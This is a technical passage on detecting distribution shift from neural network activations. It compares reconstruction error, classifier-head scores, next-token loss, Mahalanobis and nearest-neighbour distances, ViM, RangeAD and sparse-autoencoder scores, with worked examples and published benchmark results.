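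The image error may also have missed the 1s because a 1 contains little ink, so even a poor reconstruction gets few pixels wrong. *Wasserstein normalized autoencoder for anomaly detection* (CMS Collaboration, 2025) uses the term "complexity bias" for cases in which an autoencoder reconstructs outliers well because they are less complex than its training data.

In *Improving Reconstruction Autoencoder Out-of-distribution Detection with Mahalanobis Distance*, Denouden, Salay and colleagues (2018) report results that fit this pattern. They trained autoencoders on one digit at a time and tested them on the others. Reconstruction error had an AUROC of 0.999 when 1s were the normal digit, but the best autoencoder reached only 0.778 with 8s, which have more strokes to rebuild than most digits.

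Blur is a starker example because it can lower reconstruction error. Yamaç and colleagues tested the variational autoencoder from Stable Diffusion, an image generator. A variational autoencoder encodes each input as a probability distribution over codes, and training keeps these distributions close to a standard bell curve. The researchers measured reconstruction quality by peak signal-to-noise ratio, a logarithmic scale on which ten more decibels mean a tenth of the squared error. Sharp video frames averaged 27.59 decibels and the most strongly blurred versions averaged 37.01, so the squared error on the blurred frames was roughly a ninth as large.

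Compression discards fine detail, and blurring had already removed most of it, so the blurred frames tended to have lower reconstruction error than the sharp ones. They looked more normal as the blur grew stronger, with AUROC falling from 0.355 for the mildest blur to 0.035 for the strongest. This ready-made autoencoder had not been fitted to the sharp frames, so the result shows the bias clearly but not how large it would be after fitting.

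Reversing the score would not solve the problem, because rain streaks add detail to photographs, and on rainy photographs the same autoencoder had an average AUROC of 0.791 with high error treated as anomalous. An operator could flag both very low and very high errors, which would catch much of the strong blur and the generated non-digit with an error of 0.014. This would still miss an activation that is extreme along the directions in which the normal data varies but has an ordinary reconstruction error.

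These errors are measured on pixels, and a blurred image does not necessarily produce a simpler activation. But a shift that shrinks the activations can have a similar effect, because it also lowers the raw error. Bouman and Heskes cite a 2022 proposal by Zhou that autoencoders reconstruct some unfamiliar inputs well because those inputs produce smaller activations.

### Remedies and what they assume

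Each remedy below adds a condition that ordinary training lacks and an assumption about future shifts. Most of the evidence comes from raw images or, in one case, particle physics. The tests of kernel PCA and outlier exposure use activations, but only from image classifiers.

**Distance in the compressed space.** The code of (50,50) is far from the reference codes even though its reconstruction is perfect. To detect such inputs, Denouden and colleagues added the Mahalanobis distance of the code to the reconstruction error, after dividing each by its standard deviation on held-out normal images. At the code size where reconstruction error alone worked best, the combined score had a higher AUROC than the error alone for eight of the ten digits. The AUROC rose from 0.861 to 0.912 for 3s but fell from 0.920 to 0.802 for 5s.

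The added distance helped most when the code was moderately too large. For 2s, increasing the code from 4 numbers to 64 lowered the AUROC of the error alone from 0.900 to 0.696 but raised the AUROC of the combined score from 0.918 to 0.937. At the largest code size tested, about as many numbers as the image has pixels, the combined score did worse than the error alone (0.599 against 0.652).

This remedy assumes that normal codes form one cluster and that shifted inputs have codes outside it. If there are several clusters, the overall mean can lie in the empty space between them, and an anomaly there would be close to the mean. The blend of a 0 and a 1 had a code in such a space. Bouman and Heskes doubt that distances or densities in the compressed space are generally reliable.

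**Kernel methods.** Under a Gaussian kernel, (50,50) is not similar to any reference activation, so kernel PCA would give it a large error. But Fang and colleagues found that this kernel performed very badly on real activations unless they first scaled each one to length 1. Scaling moves (50,50) and (4,4) to the same point, so kernel PCA gives them the same error and again misses the shift. The method therefore depends on shifted activations differing from normal ones in direction, and on a kernel suited to that difference. The researchers chose the kernels and tuned their parameters by hand.

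On ImageNet, the version based on random functions had an AUROC of 0.981 for photographs of textures but only 0.789 for photographs of places. A threshold that passed 95% of normal images also passed an average of 49% of shifted images across the four collections.

**Normalized autoencoders.** These treat low error as high probability. Each input x has the probability density

p(x) = exp(−error(x)) / Ω

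where Ω makes the total probability equal to one. Because the total is fixed, training cannot make every input probable. It has to lower the error on the training data relative to the error elsewhere. In practice, each step lowers the error on a batch of training inputs and raises it on samples drawn from p. A random walk that drifts towards low error produces these samples. If the walk reaches (50,50), training raises the error there.

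The CMS Collaboration, which runs a particle detector at CERN, used this idea to look for unusual jets (sprays of particles) in simulated collisions. Ordinary autoencoders reconstructed the unusual jets too well, and existing normalized autoencoders trained unstably and could still reconstruct outliers. The collaboration trained its network to minimize the Wasserstein distance between its samples and the training data, which is the smallest average distance the points in one set must move to match the other. This made training stable, and the reconstruction error separated many kinds of unusual jets from ordinary ones.

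The method needs no examples of a shift, but it can only remove the regions of low error that its random walk finds. Finding them is harder in more dimensions, and an activation has hundreds or thousands.

**Training with perturbed inputs.** Yamaç and colleagues take a normal input x, perturb it to get x̃, and let x̂ be the reconstruction of x̃. With *d* for distance, they add this term to the usual training loss:

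d(x̂, x) + max(0, α · d(x̃, x) − d(x̂, x̃))

The first part pulls the reconstruction towards the clean input x. The second pushes it away from the perturbed input x̃ until the distance between them is at least α times the size of the perturbation. For example, if x is (2,2), x̃ is (3,1) and α is 1, returning (2,2) makes both parts zero, while copying (3,1) makes each √2.

The training images were sharp photographs, and the test images came from 16 sets degraded by noise, blur, rain or underwater haze. The plain autoencoder's code was three-quarters the size of the image, so it copied nearly everything and had an average AUROC of 0.504. Adding the extra term raised this to 0.929, and training a second autoencoder on the first one's codes raised it to 0.941. The training perturbations included artificial blur and noise but no rain or underwater scenes, so the method transferred to some kinds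 of degradation that were absent from training.

Part of that transfer may come from the choice of clean images. For rain and underwater scenes, the clean images came from a separate collection with finer detail. One set of blurred photographs had an AUROC of 0.947 against its own sharp originals and 0.998 against that collection. On the mildest blur, the plain autoencoder did better than the new method, with an AUROC of 0.727 compared with 0.608.

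The gains were also much smaller when the anomalies were new kinds of object. On CIFAR-10, with one class as normal and the other nine as anomalies, the average AUROC rose from 0.690 to 0.713, and to 0.717 with the second stage. In that test the researchers also used a validation set containing anomalies, which an operator would not have, to decide which stage of training to keep. The method relies on future shifts moving inputs away from the normal data in roughly the same directions as the perturbations did.

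**Exposure to known outliers.** An operator who has examples of unfamiliar inputs can train on them. Shen and colleagues fit one subspace to normal activations and another to outlier activations, then retrain the classifier so that each group fits its own subspace and not the other. The anomaly score is the error in the normal subspace minus the error in the outlier subspace. The point (50,50) would look anomalous only if the outlier subspace reconstructed it better than the normal subspace did, which is impossible if the error in the normal subspace is zero.

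With ImageNet as the normal data and images from a larger version of ImageNet as outliers, retraining gave an average AUROC of 0.911, compared with 0.875 for the random-function version of kernel PCA. Retraining changes the model the operator wanted to monitor, but a version that left the network frozen and learned only the subspaces still reached 0.882.

Most of the improvement over kernel PCA came on shifted images that resembled the normal ones, where the AUROC rose from 0.813 to 0.885. On more distant shifts, the two methods performed about equally. The remedy relies on the known outliers differing from normal data in the ways that future shifts will. In a harder test, Shen and colleagues used 100 ImageNet classes as normal data and 800 others as the known outliers. The AUROC was 0.808, below the 0.858 of standard outlier exposure, which only trains the classifier to assign outliers equal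 probability across all classes.

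## How can a classifier head give a loss without labels?

Training a classifier head usually means making its cross-entropy small. For an input whose true class is *y*, the cross-entropy is

loss = −log p_y

where p_y is the probability that the head gives to that class and the logarithm is natural. A head that gives the true class a probability of 0.9 has a loss of 0.105, and one that gives it 0.01 has a loss of 4.6. A rising loss would be a good reason to suspect a shift, but computing it requires *y*, which nobody knows yet in deployment.

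Without labels, an operator can compute a stand-in for the label from the head's own output. Softmax confidence, entropy and logit energy are closely related scores obtained this way. Alternatively, the operator can train a head on a different task whose labels come with the data, such as identifying which machine made a recording. Only this second method gives a loss in the ordinary sense, because the label can differ from the head's prediction.

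### The head's own guess

The simplest stand-in is the class with the highest probability. The loss is then

loss = −log(max_k p_k)

This loss falls whenever the top probability rises, so it ranks inputs in the same order as the negative of the top probability and has the same AUROC. Hendrycks and Gimpel popularized using the top probability to detect unfamiliar inputs after finding that classifiers are less confident on them than on familiar ones (Primus, Zwifl and Widmer, 2021, *CP-JKU Submission to DCASE’21*).

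The two rankings can differ for batch averages. Suppose the top probabilities are 0.70 and 0.70 in one batch and 0.99 and 0.42 in another. The second batch has the higher average confidence (0.705 against 0.70) but also the higher average loss (0.44 against 0.36), because the negative logarithm of 0.42 is large (0.87).

Unlike the true loss, this loss also has a maximum. With three classes, the top probability is at least 1/3, so the loss can't exceed log 3, or about 1.10. If the input is a truck and the head assigns 0.99 to "cat" and 0.001 to "truck", the true loss is 6.9, but the loss against the head's own guess is 0.01. The score measures how undecided the head is, which may or may not track its accuracy.

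### Entropy

Instead of choosing one label, the monitor can average the loss over all possible labels, weighting each by the head's own probability for it:

entropy = −Σ_k p_k log p_k

This would be the expected true loss if the head's probabilities were correct, but we have no particular reason to think they are under a shift.

Entropy and confidence rank inputs identically when there are two classes, but they can disagree when there are three or more. If the head's predicted class is used as the label, probabilities of (0.5, 0.5, 0) give a loss of 0.69 and (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) give 0.51, so the first input looks more anomalous. Their entropies are 0.69 and 0.95, so the second looks more anomalous by entropy. Entropy is more sensitive to a shift that spreads probability thinly over many classes, while the top probability is enough to detect a shift that splits it about evenly between two.

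### Logit energy

Both scores so far use probabilities, while logit energy uses the logits themselves. With z_k for the logit of class *k*, softmax gives

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Taking minus the logarithm of both sides gives

−log p_k = log Σ_j exp(z_j) − z_k

If *k* is the head's own guess, z_k is the largest logit, so

loss = log Σ_j exp(z_j) − max_k z_k

The first term on the right is the log-sum-exp of the logits, and logit energy is minus that term. Rearranging gives

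logit energy = −(largest logit) − loss

When the head is confident, the loss is close to zero, so the logit energy is roughly the negative of the largest logit. High energy means that no class has a large logit, and it counts as anomalous.

Logit energy retains the overall level of the logits, which softmax discards. The logits (4, 1, 0) and (1, −2, −3) produce identical probabilities, but their logit energies are −4.07 and −1.07. The second input might give only weak evidence for every class, which neither confidence nor entropy could reveal. But ordinary cross-entropy training does not set this level directly, because its loss also depends only on the differences between logits. How well the level indicates familiarity therefore has to be tested empirically.

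The identity also shows that the two scores can rank inputs in opposite orders. When two inputs have the same largest logit, the one with the higher loss has the lower logit energy. For example, the logits (4, 4, 4) give all three classes equal probability, and their loss is 1.10, compared with 0.066 for (4, 1, 0). But their logit energy is −5.10, lower than the −4.07 for (4, 1, 0), so they count as more familiar by that score.

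### Three inputs

For the logits (4, 1, 0), the exponentials are 54.6, 2.7 and 1. They sum to 58.3, whose logarithm is 4.066. Subtracting the largest logit leaves a loss of 0.066. The same steps for two other inputs give the following:

| Input | Logits | Top probability | Loss against own guess | Entropy | Logit energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (4, 1, 0) | 0.936 | 0.066 | 0.27 | −4.07 |
| B | (1.2, 1, 0.8) | 0.402 | 0.91 | 1.09 | −2.11 |
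| C | (8, 2, 0) | 0.997 | 0.003 | 0.02 | −8.00 |

If B is the shifted input, all three scores work, because B has the highest value on each. But B could equally be a normal photograph that is hard to classify, and C could be the shifted input. C would then be the most familiar of the three inputs by every score, and any threshold low enough to flag C would also flag A and B.

C is a realistic case. Its logits are twice those of A, and if the head only multiplies the activation by a weight matrix, doubling an activation doubles its logits. C could therefore be A doubled, well outside the range of the reference data.

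### A label the monitor makes itself

Rotation prediction avoids the stand-in label. The monitoring software turns an image by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, and a small head, trained in the same way on reference images, guesses the angle of each copy. The software knows the right answers because it did the turning. The score is the average cross-entropy over the four copies:

score = −(1/4) · Σ_r log p(r | image turned by r)

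A head that can't detect the angle gives each of the four angles a probability of 1/4, so the score is log 4, or about 1.39. The score should be much lower on familiar scenes. Primus and colleagues mention a general form of this approach, in which a classifier predicts how strongly an input has been altered.

The score depends on how easy an image is to orient, which does not always match how familiar it is. A plate photographed from directly above looks almost the same at every angle, so it scores near 1.39 even if the reference data contain many plates. An unfamiliar animal standing on grass under a blue sky may score low, because the head can predict the image's orientation from the sky alone.

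### Machine sounds: the DCASE challenge

The longest-running public test of such a loss against reconstruction error uses factory sounds. Since 2020, Task 2 of DCASE (Detection and Classification of Acoustic Scenes and Events), a yearly research challenge, has asked teams to recognize faulty machines from their sound after training only on recordings of healthy ones. In the early editions, each recording had a tag for its "section", roughly the individual machine or product that made it. A factory would know the section too, so the label is available in deployment.

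*Description and Discussion on DCASE 2021 Challenge Task 2* (Kawaguchi, Imoto and colleagues, 2021) describes the organizers' two baseline systems. One was an autoencoder that reconstructed the spectrogram, a grid of sound energy by pitch and time, and used the reconstruction error as the score. It therefore worked on the input, not on another network's activations. The other was MobileNetV2, a small image classifier trained on spectrograms as images to identify which of six sections of the same machine type a recording came from.

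The classifier split each recording into *B* overlapping pictures. With p_b for the probability it gave to the correct section for picture *b*, the anomaly score was

score = (1/B) · Σ_b log((1 − p_b) / p_b)

For a single picture, the DCASE term ranks inputs as cross-entropy does, since both fall as p_b rises. Near certainty, however, the DCASE term falls much faster. When p_b goes from 0.9 to 0.99, cross-entropy falls from 0.105 to 0.010, while the DCASE term falls from −2.20 to −4.60. A few very confident pictures can therefore offset a doubtful one in the average. *Time-weighted Frequency Domain Audio Representation with GMM Estimator for Anomalous Sound Detection* (2023) describes other systems that use cross-entropy itself, the negative log-likelihood of the known machine identity.

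To tell six fans apart, a head has to learn fine differences between them, and a worn bearing may disturb the details that identify fan 3. But Kawaguchi and colleagues note that such detectors degrade severely when the sections sound too similar or too different. If they are too similar, the head can't identify even a healthy machine, so normal recordings have a high loss. If they are too different, the head may need only a crude cue, such as the pitch of the hum, which the damage doesn't change.

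On the 2021 data, the autoencoder baseline did better on toy cars, toy trains and slide rails, and the classifier baseline did better on the other four machine types, according to *Autoencoder with Group-based Decoder and Multi-task Optimization for Anomalous Sound Detection* (2023). The better baseline could also differ between sections of the same machine type. Under the original recording conditions, the autoencoder had an AUROC of 0.667 on one section of fans and the classifier had 0.436, but on the next section the autoencoder had 0.674 and the classifier had 0.783.

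A better classifier had a larger lead over the autoencoder. The challenge ranks systems by the harmonic mean of AUROC and a partial AUROC that covers only false-positive rates up to 10%. Random guessing scores about 0.5. On the three sections with published fault labels, the official classifier scored 0.582 and the official autoencoder 0.572, while Primus and colleagues scored 0.648 with their classifier and 0.567 with their autoencoder. They had adjusted their classifier's receptive field, the stretch of the spectrogram that each output depends on, to maximize anomaly detection. That adjustment requires recordings of known faults, which an operator with only healthy machines would not have.

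The top five teams of 2021 all used both approaches. The teams in first, fourth and fifth place combined classifier scores with models of normal sound, such as autoencoders. The teams in second and third place trained a network to identify machines, then fitted a model of normal data to its activations.

From 2021 the challenge also included recordings of healthy machines under new conditions, such as a conveyor running more slowly in winter. These recordings have shifted, but the machines are not faulty, so a high score counts as a mistake. The figures therefore measure fault detection, and a system can do badly because it detects shifts.

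*Description and Discussion on DCASE 2022 Challenge Task 2* (Dohi, Imoto and colleagues, 2022) reports results for the autoencoder and the classifier on one section of toy trains. The autoencoder separated faulty trains from healthy ones with an AUROC of 0.841 under the original conditions. When the healthy trains came from the new conditions, its AUROC was 0.155, so those trains mostly scored higher than the faulty ones. This would have helped an operator who wanted to detect the change in conditions. The classifier's AUROCs were 0.632 and 0.443, but its results varied more between training runs. Under the original conditions, the standard deviation of its AUROC over five runs was 0.256, compared with 0.004 for the autoencoder.

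Since 2023 the organizers have supplied only one section for each machine type, because a customer may own just one machine of a new kind. This removed the task of telling machines of the same type apart, so the organizers dropped the classifier baseline. Both official baselines in the 2025 edition are autoencoder scores. One is the squared reconstruction error, and the other is the Mahalanobis distance between the input and its reconstruction.

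*Description and Discussion on DCASE 2025 Challenge Task 2* (Nishida, Harada and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 2025 edition drew 119 submissions from 35 teams, of which 20 beat both baselines. In the published ranking (DCASE, 2025), the winner scored 0.616, the Mahalanobis baseline 0.565 and the squared-error baseline 0.544. Classification was still common in training. The teams in first, fourth and fifth place fine-tuned large pretrained audio networks to recognize operating conditions or similar attributes, and the third-placed team trained small classifiers from scratch. The runner-up used pretrained networks without changing them.

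The 2026 task added a second microphone, farther from the machine, to pick up background noise. According to DCASE (2026), the winner scored 0.702, while the squared-error autoencoder scored 0.598 and ranked 68th among all submitted systems. The Mahalanobis version, the better of the two in 2025, ranked 137th. At its chosen threshold, it flagged every recording from four of the five machines, whether or not the machine was healthy. The machines differed from those used in 2025, so the higher scores do not measure progress since then.

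The winning system used a classification loss only for training. In *The MERL Systems for DCASE 2026 Challenge Task 2*, Fujimura, Wichern and colleagues (2026) taught a pretrained audio network to use the far microphone to remove noise from its activations, then fine-tuned it to classify recordings by machine and operating condition. Where operating conditions were not given, they grouped similar recordings automatically and used the groups as classes. The anomaly score was the distance from a recording's activations to the nearest ones from healthy machines.

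They also measured how much the classification step helped, using a development set of seven machine types and the same distance score throughout. The step raised the result for three of four networks, by 0.007 to 0.012, and lowered it by 0.004 for the fourth. Removing noise with the far microphone added 0.029 and 0.039 to the two networks without the classification step. Classification therefore helped modestly, even though the deployed system no longer used its loss.

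### The next token as a label

A language model's head is a classifier whose classes are all the tokens in its vocabulary. When the model reads a prompt, each token is the right answer to the prediction it made one step earlier. The loss at position *t* is

loss_t = −log p(token_t | earlier tokens)

and the prompt's score is usually the average over its tokens. This requires no extra network and no labelling. Text in an unfamiliar language or format tends to have a high loss because the model predicts it badly.

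The score measures predictability, however, and unfamiliar text can be predictable. Suppose a string of ten nonsense tokens has a loss of 9 per token when it first appears, and someone repeats it until the prompt is 500 tokens long. Transformers are good at continuing a pattern from earlier in the same text. Elhage and colleagues traced this ability in small models to attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and raise the probability of whatever followed it. If each token in the repeats has a loss of 0.05, the average over the prompt is

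(10 × 9 + 490 × 0.05) / 500 = 0.23

If ordinary prose averages 3, the nonsense scores as far more normal. Averaging only over the first appearance of each string would bring the score back to 9.

Ordinary text can also be unpredictable. No model can reliably predict the digits of a stranger's phone number, so each digit has an expected loss of at least log 10, or 2.30, however many phone numbers were in the training data. One correction is to subtract the entropy of the model's prediction from the loss. If the model gives each possible digit a probability of 0.1, the entropy is also 2.30 and the difference is zero. The difference is large when the model gives one token a high probability and a different token appears. The correction doesn't help with the repeated nonsense, because the loss and the entropy are both close to zero after the first copy.

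The next token is not an independent label when the model itself wrote the text. If the model always outputs its most probable token, the label is the model's own prediction and the loss is minus the log of the top probability. If it samples tokens from its probabilities, the expected loss at each step is the entropy of those probabilities. The loss on a chatbot's replies therefore measures how uncertain the model is, whereas the user's messages still supply independent labels.

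### What a head cannot register

In most image classifiers the head is a single layer that computes its logits from the activation h as

z = W h + b

The matrix W has one row of weights per class, and b has one fixed offset per class. If a direction v satisfies W v = 0, adding any multiple of v to the activation leaves every logit unchanged. No score computed from the logits can detect a shift along v, however large.

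There are usually many such directions. A ResNet-18 trained on airplanes, cats and trucks has 512 numbers in its last activation but only three rows of weights in its head, so at least 509 independent directions have no effect on the logits. At least one more has no effect on confidence or entropy, because these do not change when all the logits rise by the same amount. This is an example of the problem that Rabanser and colleagues conceded, that many inputs lead to the same output. It is less of a problem for language models. Llama 3.1 8B has about 128,000 possible tokens and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers, so there need not be any direction that leaves the logits unchanged, although some may have very little effect.

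Reconstruction error can detect some of the shifts that the head misses. In the two-number example, the reference activations lie along the direction (1,1). Suppose a head for two classes computes the logits x₁ + x₂ and −(x₁ + x₂). The points (3,1) and (2,2) both have the logits (4, −4), so the head gives them the same loss, but PCA gives them errors of 2 and 0. Neither kind of score detects the distant point (50,50). Its reconstruction error is 0, and its logits of (100, −100) make the loss practically zero and the logit energy very low.

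The head is confidently wrong about such points because of how it divides up activation space. A linear head separates two or more classes with flat boundaries, and the region it assigns to a class such as "cat" usually extends without limit. Moving an activation outwards through that region tends to widen the gap between the top logit and the rest, so the top probability approaches 1 where there were no training examples.

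A head can also be confidently wrong about activations that lie close to those of a known class. In the three-class ResNet-18, the dogs' activations landed among those of the cats, so a head that is confident about those cats will be just as confident that the dogs are cats.

Using a label that comes with the data, such as the fan's identity, catches some of these errors. If a recording comes from fan 3 and the head gives fan 2 a probability of 0.99, the loss against the head's guess is 0.01, but the loss against the known identity is at least 4.6. If fan 3 is damaged but still sounds normal enough that the head gives it a probability of 0.99, both losses are 0.01 and the fault goes unnoticed.

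## How do the two scores compare with each other and with simple distances?

PCA's reconstruction error does not depend on where in the reference subspace an activation lies, and a head's score does not depend on directions orthogonal to its weights. The directions that affect the head's score may lie inside the subspace, outside it, or partly in both, so an activation can be unusual by one score but not by the other.

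Suppose each activation is a vector (x₁, x₂, x₃). The reference activations vary in x₁ and x₂, but their x₃ is always zero, so PCA keeps the first two axes. One class is centred at (3,0,0) and the other at (−3,0,0), and the head's logits are x₁ and −x₁.

| Activation | Reconstruction error | Loss against the head's own guess |
|---|---|---|
| (3,0,2) | 4 | 0.002 |
| (0,0,0) | 0 | 0.69 |
| (3,40,0) | 0 | 0.002 |

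Only reconstruction error detects (3,0,2), because the head does not use the third axis. The point (0,0,0) lies inside the PCA subspace but halfway between the classes, so only the head detects it. Neither score detects (3,40,0), which is far out along an axis that PCA keeps and the head does not use.

### Which directions carry the signal

In a real network, the directions that reveal a shift can contribute little to classification. Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, examined a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, whose last activation has 512 dimensions. A classifier that used only the nine directions of greatest variance was 94.1% accurate, the same as one that used all 512. One that used only the other 503 was 20.5% accurate.

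The order was reversed for detecting photographed house numbers. The Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.939 with all the directions, 0.881 with the top nine and 0.941 with the other 503. The 503 directions that were nearly useless for classification were therefore enough for detection. PCA discards this kind of direction, and reconstruction error measures it.

Logit energy does better on some other shifts. In *ViM*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2022) computed both scores from the same activations of BiT, a large ResNet trained on ImageNet. In place of the reconstruction error, they used the unsquared distance from the reference subspace, which ranks inputs in the same order. This distance had a higher AUROC than logit energy on photographs of textures (0.977 against 0.811), but a lower one on iNaturalist, a collection of photographs of species (0.768 against 0.845).

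Wang and colleagues suggest that the species photographs require fine distinctions between classes, which the distance from one shared subspace does not capture. Of the four shifted sets, those photographs were also the closest to the subspace, at an average distance of 4.65, compared with 8.16 for the textures.

### Adding the scores together

Virtual-logit matching (ViM), the method that Wang and colleagues proposed, turns the distance from the subspace into the logit of an extra "unfamiliar" class. With *r* for that distance and z_k for the ordinary logits, the score is the softmax probability of the extra class:

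score = exp(αr) / (exp(αr) + Σ_k exp(z_k))

The constant α puts the distance on the same scale as the logits. It is the average largest logit on the reference data divided by the average *r*. The score ranks inputs in the same order as a simple sum:

αr + logit energy

An input therefore looks unfamiliar if it lies far from the subspace, if no class has a large logit, or both. Fitting the method requires no examples of a shift. Wang and colleagues tried multiplying α by various factors and found that leaving it unchanged worked best overall.

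They tested six ImageNet classifiers on four shifted sets. These are the average AUROCs:

| Model | Distance from subspace | Logit energy | Mahalanobis | ViM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiT | 0.841 | 0.785 | 0.866 | 0.909 |
| ViT | 0.929 | 0.949 | 0.960 | 0.962 |
| RepVGG | 0.842 | 0.764 | 0.861 | 0.878 |
| ResNet-50d | 0.870 | 0.711 | 0.883 | 0.892 |
| Swin | 0.929 | 0.878 | 0.922 | 0.941 |
| DeiT | 0.842 | 0.728 | 0.850 | 0.853 |

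The distance from the subspace beat logit energy on every model except ViT, and ViM, which combines the two scores, beat both on all six models. But the Mahalanobis distance beat the distance from the subspace on five of the six, and ViM was only slightly better than the Mahalanobis distance on most models.

Adding two scores also cannot detect an anomaly that both miss. In the earlier two-number example, the head's logits are x₁ + x₂ and −(x₁ + x₂). If α is 2, the sum is −4.00 for the ordinary point (2,2) and −1.17 for (3,1), so ViM correctly ranks (3,1) as more anomalous. But the sum is −100 for the distant point (50,50), so ViM would rank that point as by far the most familiar of the three.

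READ, which Jiang, Ge and colleagues introduced in a 2023 paper of that name, combines reconstruction with a distance to the nearest class instead of a head's loss. Its autoencoder rebuilds the image's pixels. The classifier then processes both the original and the rebuilt image, which gives two activations, h and ĥ. With μ_c for the mean activation of class *c* and C for the covariance of activations around their class means, the score is

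distance = min_c (h − μ_c)ᵀ C⁻¹ (h − μ_c)

error = (h − ĥ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (h − ĥ)

score = distance + λ · error

When activations are compared, a difference in pixels counts only if it changes what the classifier computes. The weight λ corrects for autoencoders' tendency to rebuild simple images well. Jiang and colleagues estimated each image's complexity with a lossless compression program. They set λ to 0.5 for images whose complexity was within the range of the middle 90% of training images, and to 1 for simpler or more complex ones.

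On a CIFAR-10 classifier and nine shifted sets, the average AUROC was 0.902 for the class distance, 0.754 for the reconstruction error, and 0.908 for their unweighted sum. The sum improved more on the distance at a threshold that passed 95% of normal images, where it cut the share of shifted images that also passed from 46.3% to 37.6%. Adding the complexity weights reduced that share to 33.3%.

The full method also perturbed each image slightly before scoring it. It reached 0.980 on textures, compared with 0.854 for logit energy. On CIFAR-100, which contains similar small photographs of other classes, it reached only 0.792, compared with 0.871 for logit energy. The tests of BiT showed much the same division.

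### Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour distance

An autoencoder has to justify its cost against two simpler scores, neither of which requires training another network. The squared Mahalanobis distance of an activation z from the reference mean μ is

d²(z) = (z − μ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (z − μ) = Σᵢ yᵢ² / vᵢ

Here C is the covariance of the reference activations, yᵢ is the activation's coordinate along the *i*-th principal direction, and vᵢ is the reference variance along that direction. PCA's reconstruction error sums yᵢ² over the discarded directions only, without dividing by vᵢ. The Mahalanobis distance also includes the directions that PCA keeps, and it gives more weight to departures along directions in which the reference activations hardly vary.

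Suppose the reference activations in the two-number example have a mean of zero, a variance of 4 along the diagonal and a variance of 0.25 across it. The point (3,1) has squared coordinates of 8 along the diagonal and 2 across it, so

d² = 8/4 + 2/0.25 = 2 + 8 = 10

For (50,50), the squared coordinates are 5,000 and 0, so

d² = 5,000/4 + 0/0.25 = 1,250

The Mahalanobis distance ranks (50,50) as far more anomalous than (3,1), but reconstruction error reverses the order because it is 0 for (50,50) and 2 for (3,1).

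The usual version for classifiers computes the distance to each class mean, with one covariance shared by all classes, and keeps the smallest, so it needs labelled reference data. In the three-number example, it would detect (0,0,0), which a distance from the overall mean would score as perfectly normal. In practice, the labels may not matter much for some shifts. In the house-number test by Kamoi and Kobayashi, the class version and the single-mean version both had an AUROC of 0.939.

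The nearest-neighbour score is the distance from an activation to the closest stored reference activation, or to the *k*-th closest. It assumes nothing about the shape of the reference data, but the monitor has to store many activations and search them for every input. If (2,2) is the closest stored activation to both (3,1) and (50,50), their scores are 1.41 and 67.9, which ranks them in the same order as Mahalanobis distance.

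Common versions of this score first divide each activation by its length, which reverses the order again. The distance is then 0 for (50,50) and 0.46 for (3,1).

Scaling nevertheless helps on real image models. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) found that activation lengths vary much more within and between classes than a shared covariance allows for. In a Swin transformer, long activations had large Mahalanobis distances and short ones had small distances, whether or not the image came from the reference distribution. Shifted images with short activations were therefore classed as normal.

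This explains some odd failures on artificial images, such as plain black ones, which tend to produce short activations. Müller and Hein tested 17 sets of simple synthetic images and counted a failure when at least 10% of a set passed as normal. The ordinary Mahalanobis distance failed on 10 sets with the Swin model and 14 with another transformer, but on none after scaling.

They also compared detectors on 44 ImageNet models and five shifted sets, with thresholds that passed 95% of normal images. On average, logit energy missed 53.0% of the shifted images, the nearest-neighbour score 48.9%, Mahalanobis 42.5% and ViM 41.9%. Scaling reduced the Mahalanobis figure to 34.9%. It helped all but three models, two of which were vision transformers whose activations already had fairly uniform lengths.

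Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2025), in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, divided each activation by its length raised to an adjustable power β, so that β = 0 changes nothing and β = 1 gives every activation a length of 1. The best β varied widely between models and shifts, and was sometimes negative. When β was chosen using only reference data, the Mahalanobis score missed 35.3% of shifted images on average across 12 transformers, compared with 36.0% for β = 1 and 37.2% for no scaling.

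On the same models, ViM missed 38.2% of shifted images and the nearest-neighbour score missed 40.1%. These differences between detectors are small compared with the differences between models. With no scaling, Mahalanobis missed 25.3% of shifted images on the best model and 45.7% on the worst.

### Counting neurons outside their usual range

RangeAD (Hinkamp, Klüttermann and Müller, 2026) is an even simpler score that does not need a covariance or stored activations. It records a low and a high quantile, such as the 1st and 99th percentiles, for each monitored neuron on the reference data. The anomaly score is the number of neurons whose value for a new input falls outside these limits. The network already computes these values, so the only extra work is comparing them with the limits.

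If both numbers in the two-number example normally lie between −4 and 4, the point (3,1) scores 0 and (50,50) scores 2. The limits form a box around the reference data, so RangeAD detects values that are too extreme but misses unusual combinations of ordinary values, which reconstruction error detects well. However, with thousands of neurons, an unusual combination in one layer may push some neuron in a later layer out of range.

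Hinkamp and colleagues tested RangeAD on tables, images and sounds. On 12 tabular datasets, RangeAD had an average AUROC of 0.79 with the smallest of their three networks, and the best competing method, a separate autoencoder, had 0.76. For images, they monitored a Swin transformer trained on ImageNet and used photographs of space as the shifted data. RangeAD scored between 0.91 and 0.96, depending on the layers and quantiles, and the autoencoder scored 0.19.

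The autoencoder usually reconstructed the space photographs better than the normal ones, probably because large areas of black sky are easy to rebuild. The comparison was also unfavourable to autoencoders because it used a separate model that reconstructed images rather than the transformer's activations. The researchers lacked memory and so trained this model on a tenth of the images they used to set RangeAD's limits. The image test had no Mahalanobis or nearest-neighbour baseline.

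On the tabular data, RangeAD outperformed almost all of the competing methods even when the network had random weights. Training improved the score further, but much of the signal seems to come from checking many weighted sums of the input rather than from what the network has learned.

### Sparse features and the choice of layer

Karmacharya and colleagues used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) but not their reconstruction error. After training an SAE at each chosen layer, they discarded the decoder and computed the average code for each ImageNet class. A new image's score at each layer is the cosine similarity between its code and the average code of the class the classifier predicts. The final score is the mean over the layers, and low similarity counts as anomalous. This score is closer to a class distance than to an autoencoder score, and it depends on the classifier's prediction.

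They compared it with other detectors on eight sets of images from unfamiliar classes. These are the average AUROCs:

| Detector | Vision transformer | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE similarity | 0.924 | 0.896 |
| ViM | 0.893 | 0.893 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.894 | 0.740 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.874 | 0.872 |
| Logit energy | 0.708 | 0.871 |

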